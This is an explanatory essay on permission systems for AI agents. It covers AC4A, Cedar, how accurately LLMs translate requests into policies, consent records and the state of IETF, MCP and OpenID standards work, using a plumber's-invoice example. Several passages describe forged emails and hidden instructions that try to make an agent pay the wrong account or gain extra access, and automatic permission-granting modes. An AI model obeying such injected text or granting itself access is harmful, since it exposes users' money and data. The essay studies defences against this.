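In *AC4A* (2026), Sharma and Grossman let each application arrange its data in a tree. A calendar's tree might have years at the top, then months, then days. A permission combines a place in the tree with an action:

```
Year(2026)::Month(October)::Day(15), read
```

A permission that names a day in October lets an agent read that day's events. Leaving out the day would cover the whole month, so users can choose how precise to be without learning new terms. When the agent makes a call, the application reports what access the call needs, and AC4A subtracts what the user has granted. If anything remains, AC4A blocks the call and can show the user what access was missing.

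In AC4A, users can build a permission from menus or type something like "grant access to calendar for July to see my schedule". A model translates the sentence into a permission for the user to review. AC4A can also turn active permissions back into sentences. It also works for agents that use a browser, by hiding the parts of a page the agent isn't allowed to see.

Permissions can still overlap in confusing ways. If a user grants access to October and later to all of 2026, removing the October permission doesn't stop the agent from seeing October's events. AC4A also relies on each application to report correctly what data a call needs. If a calendar reports that a call needs January's events when it reads until mid-February, AC4A will let an agent with permission only for January see February events too.

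### Cedar

Cedar is a policy language from Amazon Web Services that companies can use for people and software as well as agents. Its rules name who is acting, what they want to do and what they want to do it to. The payment rule could look like this, with the amount in cents:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"assistant",
  action == Action::"pay",
  resource == Payee::"plumber-17"
) when { context.amount <= 20000 };
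```

Cedar allows a request only if a `permit` rule covers it and no `forbid` rule does. A mail service could therefore permit an agent to read the inbox but forbid it to read messages from the user's doctor. OAuth scopes can't subtract an exception from a broader permission in this way.

Cedar's biggest advantage may be its tools for analysis. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains how a solver can search for a request that one of two sets of policies allows and the other doesn't. If it finds none, the two sets are equivalent, even if they are written differently. *Cedar* (2024) reports that its designers found the language at least as readable as two alternatives, though they acknowledge that this judgment was subjective. Engineers may well find the payment rule readable, but most people paying a plumber would prefer an ordinary sentence.

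### How accurate are the translations?

Models translate clear errands well, as the PAuth tests showed. Company policies with several conditions and exceptions are much harder.

Zhou and colleagues gave models 375 such requirements and one attempt at each. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar 97.9% of the time, but only 33.6% of its policies passed every check of what they should and shouldn't allow. Claude Opus 5 always wrote valid Cedar and got 30.7% right. The researchers also trained two much smaller models for the task, and the better one reached 48%. Newer general models may do better too, but the gap matters because a valid but incorrect policy runs without any error to warn the user.

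Checking a policy's meaning in small pieces helps. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) splits each requirement into short statements, which a person or another model reviews in plain English. The system uses the approved statements to calculate what the policy must allow and the most it may allow. A model then writes the policy, and a solver returns it with an explanation if it breaks those limits. In 200 test cases, 89% of the resulting policies matched the correct one exactly, compared with 66% when the same model wrote them directly.

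AutoCedar failed to finish three cases and got 19 wrong. All 19 wrong policies passed the solver's checks because the approved limits were wrong. In 17 of them, the limits required access that the correct policy denied.

One example from the study shows how this can happen. A musician wants "band members" to be able to download a new album. If the system records only whether someone is a band member, not which band they belong to, members of any band can download it. The solver can't detect this, so a reviewer has to notice it. The study didn't test how well human reviewers catch such mistakes.

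Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, converted 714 single sentences into access control rules. Their model fills in a fixed template with who may do what and under which condition, and ordinary code builds the policy. The rules were faithful to 95.7% of the sentences. To catch errors, the system writes each rule back in English and asks a model whether the original sentence supports it. This check sent 10.5% of the sentences to a person for review, including 26 of the 31 with errors.

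A small error rate per sentence adds up in a longer policy. If errors were independent, a ten-sentence policy would be completely right about 64% of the time (0.957¹⁰). If a reviewer corrected every error the check flagged, five of the 714 sentences would still be wrong, and a ten-sentence policy would be completely right about 93% of the time.

Checking a policy's structure is a poor substitute for checking its meaning. An earlier system's structural tests caught only 9.2% of the errors researchers had planted, such as giving access to a patient's whole record when the sentence allowed only an ID number. A policy can also lose part of its meaning after the model has finished. The software that enforces Habib's policies can't check conditions, so the normal export keeps them only as comments. A stricter export denies any permission that has a condition, which is safer but blocks legitimate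 requests.

Accuracy can also depend on how much the model has to choose from. In *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)*, Wessner (2026) had models turn requests into rules for computer networks. The best model reached 96.9% accuracy on small networks, but some fell below 20% as the networks grew. Wessner also describes an approach that reached up to 98.7% on larger networks. An agent connected to hundreds of tools might have a similar problem, so it may help to show the model only the tools relevant to the task.

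### Can people predict what a policy allows?

Even a perfect translation may not match what the user wanted, because people often struggle to state their own rules. *ConXsense* (2013) cites a study of location sharing in which the rules people wrote gave the result they wanted only 59% of the time. After people reviewed the resulting decisions and edited their rules, this rose to 65%.

Clear text doesn't guarantee understanding either. *The Challenges and Impact of Privacy Policy Comprehension* (2020) tested deliberately transparent privacy policies for a social network. Only 53% of participants correctly recalled everything in them. Predicting how a rule applies to a new case is probably harder than recalling it.

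Concrete examples look more promising. *Sketch-based Access Control* (2026) describes an interface that turned people's preferences into a policy and then tested it with short scenarios. One participant had given access to "friends", but after reading about a friend of a friend, they limited access to people they had approved by name. Another realised that a guest might need the Wi-Fi one minute before the permitted time, and added an exception. Five participants changed nothing, because the scenarios confirmed what they had meant.

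A solver could supply these scenarios. If a model produced two plausible translations of an instruction, the solver could find an action that only one of them allows, and the system could ask the user about it: "The plumber sends a second invoice for $60 tomorrow. May the agent pay that too?" The user could settle the difference without reading either policy. This would catch an error only if the translations differed on it, so if both named the same wrong payee, the user would not be asked about it.

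### Recording what the user saw

If a payment goes wrong, the user and the bank may disagree about what the user approved. *Authorization Evidence and Audit Trail for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the authorization server sign a record of the exact text on the consent screen, what the user did and when. The record can also include a rating of how much the system interpreted the request. "Transfer $100 to account X" needs no interpretation, while turning "buy cheap headphones" into a $50 limit counts as medium interpretation. The rating goes into the token for later review, but it would be more useful on the consent screen, where the user could object to the limit.

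Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the signature doesn't prove the user consented, since a dishonest authorization server could invent the whole record. The text might also have described poorly what the server allowed.

*Binding Deterministic Rendering and Display Attestations to Human-Authorization Receipts* (Schrock, 2026) addresses mismatches between the text a user approves and the action their device signs. In Schrock's example, the screen shows a $1 invoice while the device signs an $82,000 transfer. The proposal requires fixed code that always turns the same action into the same text. Anyone can later run that code on the signed action and compare the result with the text the user supposedly saw. A compromised device could still display something else, and Schrock says software alone can't rule this out.

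McGuinness's Missions keep separate fingerprints of the task and of the permissions the server derived from it. An auditor can use the fingerprints to detect whether the task or the permissions have changed since the user approved them, but not whether the server translated the task into permissions well.

Fixed code like Schrock's translates the rules into the description the user reads. A model may still draft the rules, but it can't alter that description. The description may be clumsy, especially for rules with exceptions, but a hidden instruction can't make it leave out the payee.

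### The plumber's invoice, four ways

The same errand looks very different as scopes, a structured request, a task or a set of risk labels. The scores are a judgment based on the evidence so far:

| Form | The permission | Expressive | Understandable | Portable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scopes | `gmail.readonly` and `payment_intent.outbound:write` | Low: no particular message, payee or amount | Low: the text is short, but users can't predict everything it covers | Low: each service defines its own |
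| Structured request | Read messages from `plumber@example.com`. Pay `plumber-17` once, up to $200, by 11 December | High: includes every limit the user knows in advance | Medium: the amount is clear, but the payee's ID may not be | Medium: services can share a format and still define fields differently |
| Task | "Find the plumber's invoice in my email and pay it, up to $200" | High: can also tie the payment to the invoice | Medium: the user knows the goal, but not how a service will interpret it | Medium: the sentence works anywhere, but services may read it differently |
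| Risk labels | Search: read-only, open-world. Payment: not read-only, open-world | Low: the labels would be the same for any payee or amount | Medium: "read-only" is fairly clear, but "open-world" isn't | High: the labels mean nearly the same thing on every MCP server |

The structured request scores well on expressiveness even though it would allow a $200 payment for a $140 invoice. The task could prevent the overpayment if the bank can verify the invoice total. If the email is forged, neither the request nor the task can identify the real plumber.

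Combining a task with a structured request would fix some of their weaknesses. The user would state the task and check the payee and limits the system derived from it, and ordinary code would enforce them. Services would still have to agree on the fields, so the combination wouldn't be much more portable than the structured request alone.

### Should a model explain or decide?

Some developers want models to take over more of these decisions. Human approval is easy to improve on. In Anthropic's test, its automated reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than the paid testers, and Yan's participants did worse when they wrote their own rules. A model's reviews don't suffer from boredom after many requests, and it can explain an unfamiliar permission in terms of the task. The Progent results suggest that a model can also write useful limits before an attacker can influence it.

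Other researchers want fixed terms and deterministic checks because an attacker may be able to fool a model that reads hostile text. Zhou and Zhang argue that information an agent finds can inform a decision without authorizing it. For example, a trusted directory may supply the plumber's account number, but a sentence in the plumber's email shouldn't be able to authorize a larger payment. Fixed rules are also easier to audit, and their meaning doesn't change when a company updates its model.

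A deterministic check enforces a rule every time, even a badly written one. Fixed terms can also be too coarse, as Yan's single category for spending money was. The case for using models is therefore strongest when they draft rules from the user's own words and ask about unclear points, and weakest when they read a stranger's email and then decide whether to give the agent more access. Sharma and Grossman similarly describe AC4A's "YOLO" mode, in which a model grants missing permissions automatically, as not secure.

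### An experiment that could settle it

Existing studies can't resolve this because they change several things at once or make dangerous requests unusually common. A better experiment would randomly assign people to four groups:

| | A person decides | A model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code writes the description | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| A model writes the description | Group 3 | Group 4 |

All participants would use the same agent for three weeks, with a test mailbox and real money that they could keep if the agent didn't waste it. Ordinary code would enforce the same kind of structured permissions in every group. Each person's agent would make 50 requests for extra access, one of which would come from a forged email designed to fool both the agent and any model that read it. In groups 2 and 4, the model would make the decisions, and the participants would see the descriptions afterwards.

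The researchers would ask participants in advance which actions they wanted to allow. After some of the decisions, they would show each participant a few cases, such as a $201 payment or a second invoice, and ask whether the agent could now go ahead. Comparing the answers with what the system allowed would measure understanding directly. The researchers would also record how often the forged request succeeded, how many legitimate tasks failed and how much time people spent.

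If the forged request succeeded 34% of the time in one group and 24% in another, the study would need about 320 people per group, or roughly 1,280 across four groups, for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. That is large for a study of this kind but feasible for a company whose agents have millions of users.

If the model's decisions stopped more forged requests without blocking more legitimate tasks, that would be a good reason to let models decide, at least for actions people can reverse. If the model's descriptions helped people predict permissions better but also led them to approve more forged requests, services should keep the fixed text on the approval screen and offer the model's explanation separately. If people in every group predicted the concrete cases poorly, better descriptions wouldn't be enough, and services would have to rely more on tight default limits.

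## Who could set a standard, and what stands in the way?

Several organisations are working on authorization for agents, but mostly on how to carry permissions safely between servers. Very little of this work would make a permission mean the same thing at two services. The most concrete idea for doing so is McGuinness's suggestion, in the draft on Missions, that a single industry could keep a registry of standard tasks, but nobody has built one yet.

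### The IETF's OAuth group

The IETF's OAuth working group maintains the protocol, and anyone can send it a draft. On 1 June 2026 George Fletcher, who has co-written several of the group's drafts, told a meeting that there had been 32 on agents and delegation in six months. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), Fletcher had used Claude to find and sort them but still couldn't process them all, and wondered how many were in use and how many were AI-generated. One draft that Fletcher had agreed to review turned out to have no real content.

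Another participant, Bjorn Hjelm, complained that people were proposing solutions without agreeing on the problem, and using different words for the same thing. Several authors had also used the same abbreviation, AIP, for different proposals. Hardt and one of the group's chairs, Rifaat Shekh-Yusef, had once started a guide to existing definitions of words such as "credential", which documents use in different ways. Pieter Kasselman doubted that reviving it would help much, because people rarely finish or use such guides. Specialists can't agree on what to call an agent, so they are a long way from agreeing on what a permission such as `files:write` should cover.

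They also disagreed about whether to extend OAuth or replace it. Hardt said OAuth lacked the right foundation for agents and reported three deployments of AAuth, with four more on the way. Kasselman thought the group might need both short-term fixes for existing systems and an overhaul that could take nearly a decade. A shared vocabulary could be useful either way if its terms didn't depend on OAuth, but McGuinness lists a version of Missions for other protocols as future work.

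According to the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), the IETF's leadership approved a new charter for the group three days after the meeting. The group will now develop "new mechanisms or/and extensions" for agents that act for users, including across several organisations. That wording leaves the dispute open. The charter has no item on shared permissions, and none of the group's 16 adopted drafts, listed in June in the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*, sets out a general permission vocabulary.

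An agreed description of the problem may come first. About 100 people attended a meeting on agent security in March and planned to collect use cases and write a problem statement, according to the *Minutes for IETF 125 AI Agent Security Side Meeting*. The draft by Chen and colleagues, which includes the example of Alice's picnic, is a step towards such a statement. The programme for the OAuth group's July meeting included the draft, along with talks on policy languages and on how to sort the group's work into clusters (IETF (2026)).

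The group has kept meeting since then. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a 14 September session on tying tokens to cryptographic keys, so that a thief couldn't use a stolen one. Flanagan warns that discussing a proposal doesn't mean the group has accepted it.

### Better ways to carry the same terms

Some of the new work would fix problems that agents have today. DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, describes an early draft called the Transaction Authorization Challenge. Suppose an agent tries to send $5,000 from a user's bank account:

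1. The agent's token covers the transfer, but the bank wants a person to approve it. The bank refuses the call and returns a signed description of the transfer, written in the format of Rich Authorization Requests (RAR).
2. The agent's client passes the description to the authorization server. Neither can change it without breaking the signature.
3. The authorization server decides whom to ask. This may be the user or, at a company, a compliance team.
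4. If that person approves, the server issues a token for this particular transfer.
5. The agent tries again, and the bank checks that the token matches the transfer it described.

This would have helped Alice because the park service could have told her which park the assistant wanted to book and what it cost, so she wouldn't have had to trust the assistant's explanation. But each service would still describe actions in its own RAR terms.

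The same is true of identity chaining, a specification that the IETF's leadership approved over the summer. It lets one company's authorization server vouch for a request to another company's server. The second company can then trust the record of what the user authorized, but it still needs a separate agreement about what the first company's `payments.create` means.

Some engineers are trying to work without shared meanings. In slides for the July meeting, Zehavi asked whether software could help clients find a suitable token they already hold "without fully understanding RAR semantics". That would spare users some consent screens, but it wouldn't help a client explain the permission to its user.

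### MCP, OpenID and NIST

The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but MCP's maintainers decide what goes into it. They publish a list of priorities, and a proposal needs a maintainer to sponsor it. Paul Carleton described this process to the OAuth group when Kasselman asked how MCP handled its own large number of proposals. MCP's process is much quicker than the IETF's, partly because fewer people have to agree.

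The Agentic AI Foundation's recent publications are about connecting systems. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* explains six refinements to how clients and servers find and check each other and handle long-running work. *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak*, published a week later, shows companies how to replace individual consent screens with central control. MCP's tool annotations do have shared meanings, but the group working on them can only make recommendations.

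The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, also has a project called AuthZEN. It standardises how an application asks separate policy software for a decision, and Foojay's *An Introduction to OpenID AuthZEN and authzen-enforcer, a Java SDK* (2026) presents a library for Java programs that does this. For the plumber's invoice, a bank's payment software might send:

```
{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "assistant" },
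  "action":   { "name": "pay" },
  "resource": { "type": "payee", "id": "plumber-17" },
  "context":  { "amount": 14000 }
}
```

The policy software returns yes or no. A bank could replace this software without rewriting every application, but AuthZEN doesn't specify what `pay` covers or whether 14000 is in cents.

The OpenID Foundation has standardised meanings in a narrower area. Its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines eight kinds of security event, such as the end of a login session, so that one service can signal another to cut off access. DeCock reports that a companion specification, which members were due to vote on by 10 October, defines two OAuth scopes, `ssf.read` and `ssf.manage`. These can mean the same thing at every service because the specification also defines the operations each service must support. Mail providers could do something similar, but they would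 first need a common set of mail operations.

NIST, the US standards agency, has concentrated on identity and token security. In September NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from attackers. It is also running a series of posts on agents. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued that agents need a strong identity foundation, and in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles for designing such systems. NIST can influence what the government buys, but it can't order a private mail service to change its scopes.

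### A registry of tasks

McGuinness's registry would work at a different level from all of these. Two vendors' authorization servers might turn the same Mission into different permissions, so an industry could agree on a list of standard task types, each with a template for the authority that type of task needs.

Suppose the accounting industry registered a task called `pay-supplier-invoice`. The entry might look like this:

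| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Details to fill in | Invoice number, supplier and spending limit |
| Access to the accounting system | Read that invoice |
| Access to the bank | Make one payment of the invoice total, if it is within the limit, to the account on file for that supplier |
| Expiry | Seven days |

An agent could then request this task at any accounting firm whose servers used the registry, and get much the same permissions at each. This template would also keep the money out of the forger's account if the account on file was right. But the accounting industry couldn't define what the agent may read in the user's mailbox, where the plumber's invoice is.

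The templates would also need shared definitions of terms such as "the invoice total". Vendors would have a reason to register broad tasks, since an agent with permission for "general bookkeeping" would rarely have to ask for more.

McGuinness decided not to standardise a general method for turning a task into permissions. McGuinness meant the draft to be a minimum that people can implement on its own, and thinks an industry that needs its vendors to agree should write its own profile. The choice is also a good one because a general method would have to handle any goal at any service. Xu's tests showed that even a clear task can have more than one smallest set of permissions. If the method used a language model, different models could give different answers. Ordinary code would be more consistent, but it couldn't interpret a request like "handle my travel".

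*Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) defines common limits that could apply to many kinds of action. For example, a limit of 50 requests an hour resets at the start of each clock hour, so an agent could make 50 requests at 10:59 and another 50 at 11:00. That may surprise the user, but the limit would work the same way everywhere.

Even these definitions are hard to get right. Cruz says that permission to reach `example.org` also covers addresses such as `subdomain.example.org`, and in one step of the draft, the server checks whether the address ends with the allowed domain. A programmer who took that literally could let the agent reach `notexample.org`, which might belong to an attacker. Cruz's phrase "DNS suffix matching" suggests that this isn't the intended behavior.

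Cruz also standardises the format of action names as words separated by dots, such as `cms.publish`. Servers must match these names exactly. But each service decides what publishing involves, so the draft's limits are more portable between services than its actions.

### Who would gain

Services have little reason to give up their own permission terms. A service that adopted shared ones would have to rewrite its permission checks and support both versions for years, and its customers would find it easier to move to a competitor. It might accept these drawbacks if agents couldn't use it otherwise. But MCP lets an agent copy each service's scopes without understanding them, so services can attract agents without adopting shared terms.

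Agent makers would save some work if every service used the same terms for permissions, but less than they might have before language models could read each service's documentation. Like other developers, they also benefit from broad access, which means fewer errors and permission prompts. Business customers give them a reason to limit access when they insist on tighter controls, though a company can get much of what it wants by having an administrator approve servers centrally.

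The people who write the standards often work for companies that sell identity or security software. Kasselman and colleagues, for example, include employees of Ping Identity, Zscaler and Okta. These companies know the technical problems well, and they benefit when systems connect easily, whatever the permissions mean. They would not bear most of the harm if an agent misused a permission that covered someone's whole mailbox.

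Contributors' time is also scarce. Fletcher told the IETF meeting that a broader charter wouldn't achieve much if the same three people did all the work.

The commercial incentive to standardize permissions is much stronger for payments. In *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (World Economic Forum, 2026), Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, cites estimates that agents could handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion of commerce a year by 2030. He wants open standards for proving that a person authorized a purchase and set limits on it. Nobody has a comparable reason to standardize permission to read a message about a plumber. Regulators have required common terms only in a few sectors, such as health and banking.

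### Three routes to adoption

A standard could come from a central registry, from separate agreements in each sector, or from a platform so large that others copy it:

| Route | Main advantage | Main weakness | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central registry | One definition for every service | Nobody can make services use it | Limits that many actions share, such as amounts and expiry dates |
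| Sector profiles | The people who write the terms know the data | Many errands involve more than one sector | Common tasks in regulated industries |
| Dominant platform | Fast, with working software from the start | The terms suit one company, which can change them | Areas where a few companies have most of the users |

The internet already has central registries for technical names, and Cruz's draft would add seven entries to one of them, including `task` and `capabilities`. Registration keeps names distinct but doesn't make anyone adopt them. A service may also use a registered permission that doesn't quite fit its product, as Hardt feared in 2010. That risk is smaller for a spending limit than for "write access to files".

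Sector profiles have the best record, but the plumber's errand would need one for banking and another for email. The two profiles might define the same limit differently, so it would help if both took their definitions of amounts, dates and recipients from a common list.

Most agent protocols so far have spread by the third route. Anthropic created MCP, and Google created A2A and AP2. Both companies later handed their protocols to independent organisations, which made it easier for competitors to rely on them. Payment processors also adopted the allowance from OpenAI and Stripe without waiting for a regulator. The disadvantage is that everyone else inherits the first company's choices, and by the time a neutral body takes over, changing them may break existing software.

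For email, a platform probably has the best chance of setting a standard. No regulator is pressing for shared mail permissions and no industry body has a registry of them, but Google and Microsoft host a large share of the world's mailboxes. Both already let people search for messages from one sender after a given date. If both let users limit a permission to the results of such a search, in the same format, smaller providers would have a good reason to copy it. So far, neither company has had much reason to make its permissions match the other's.
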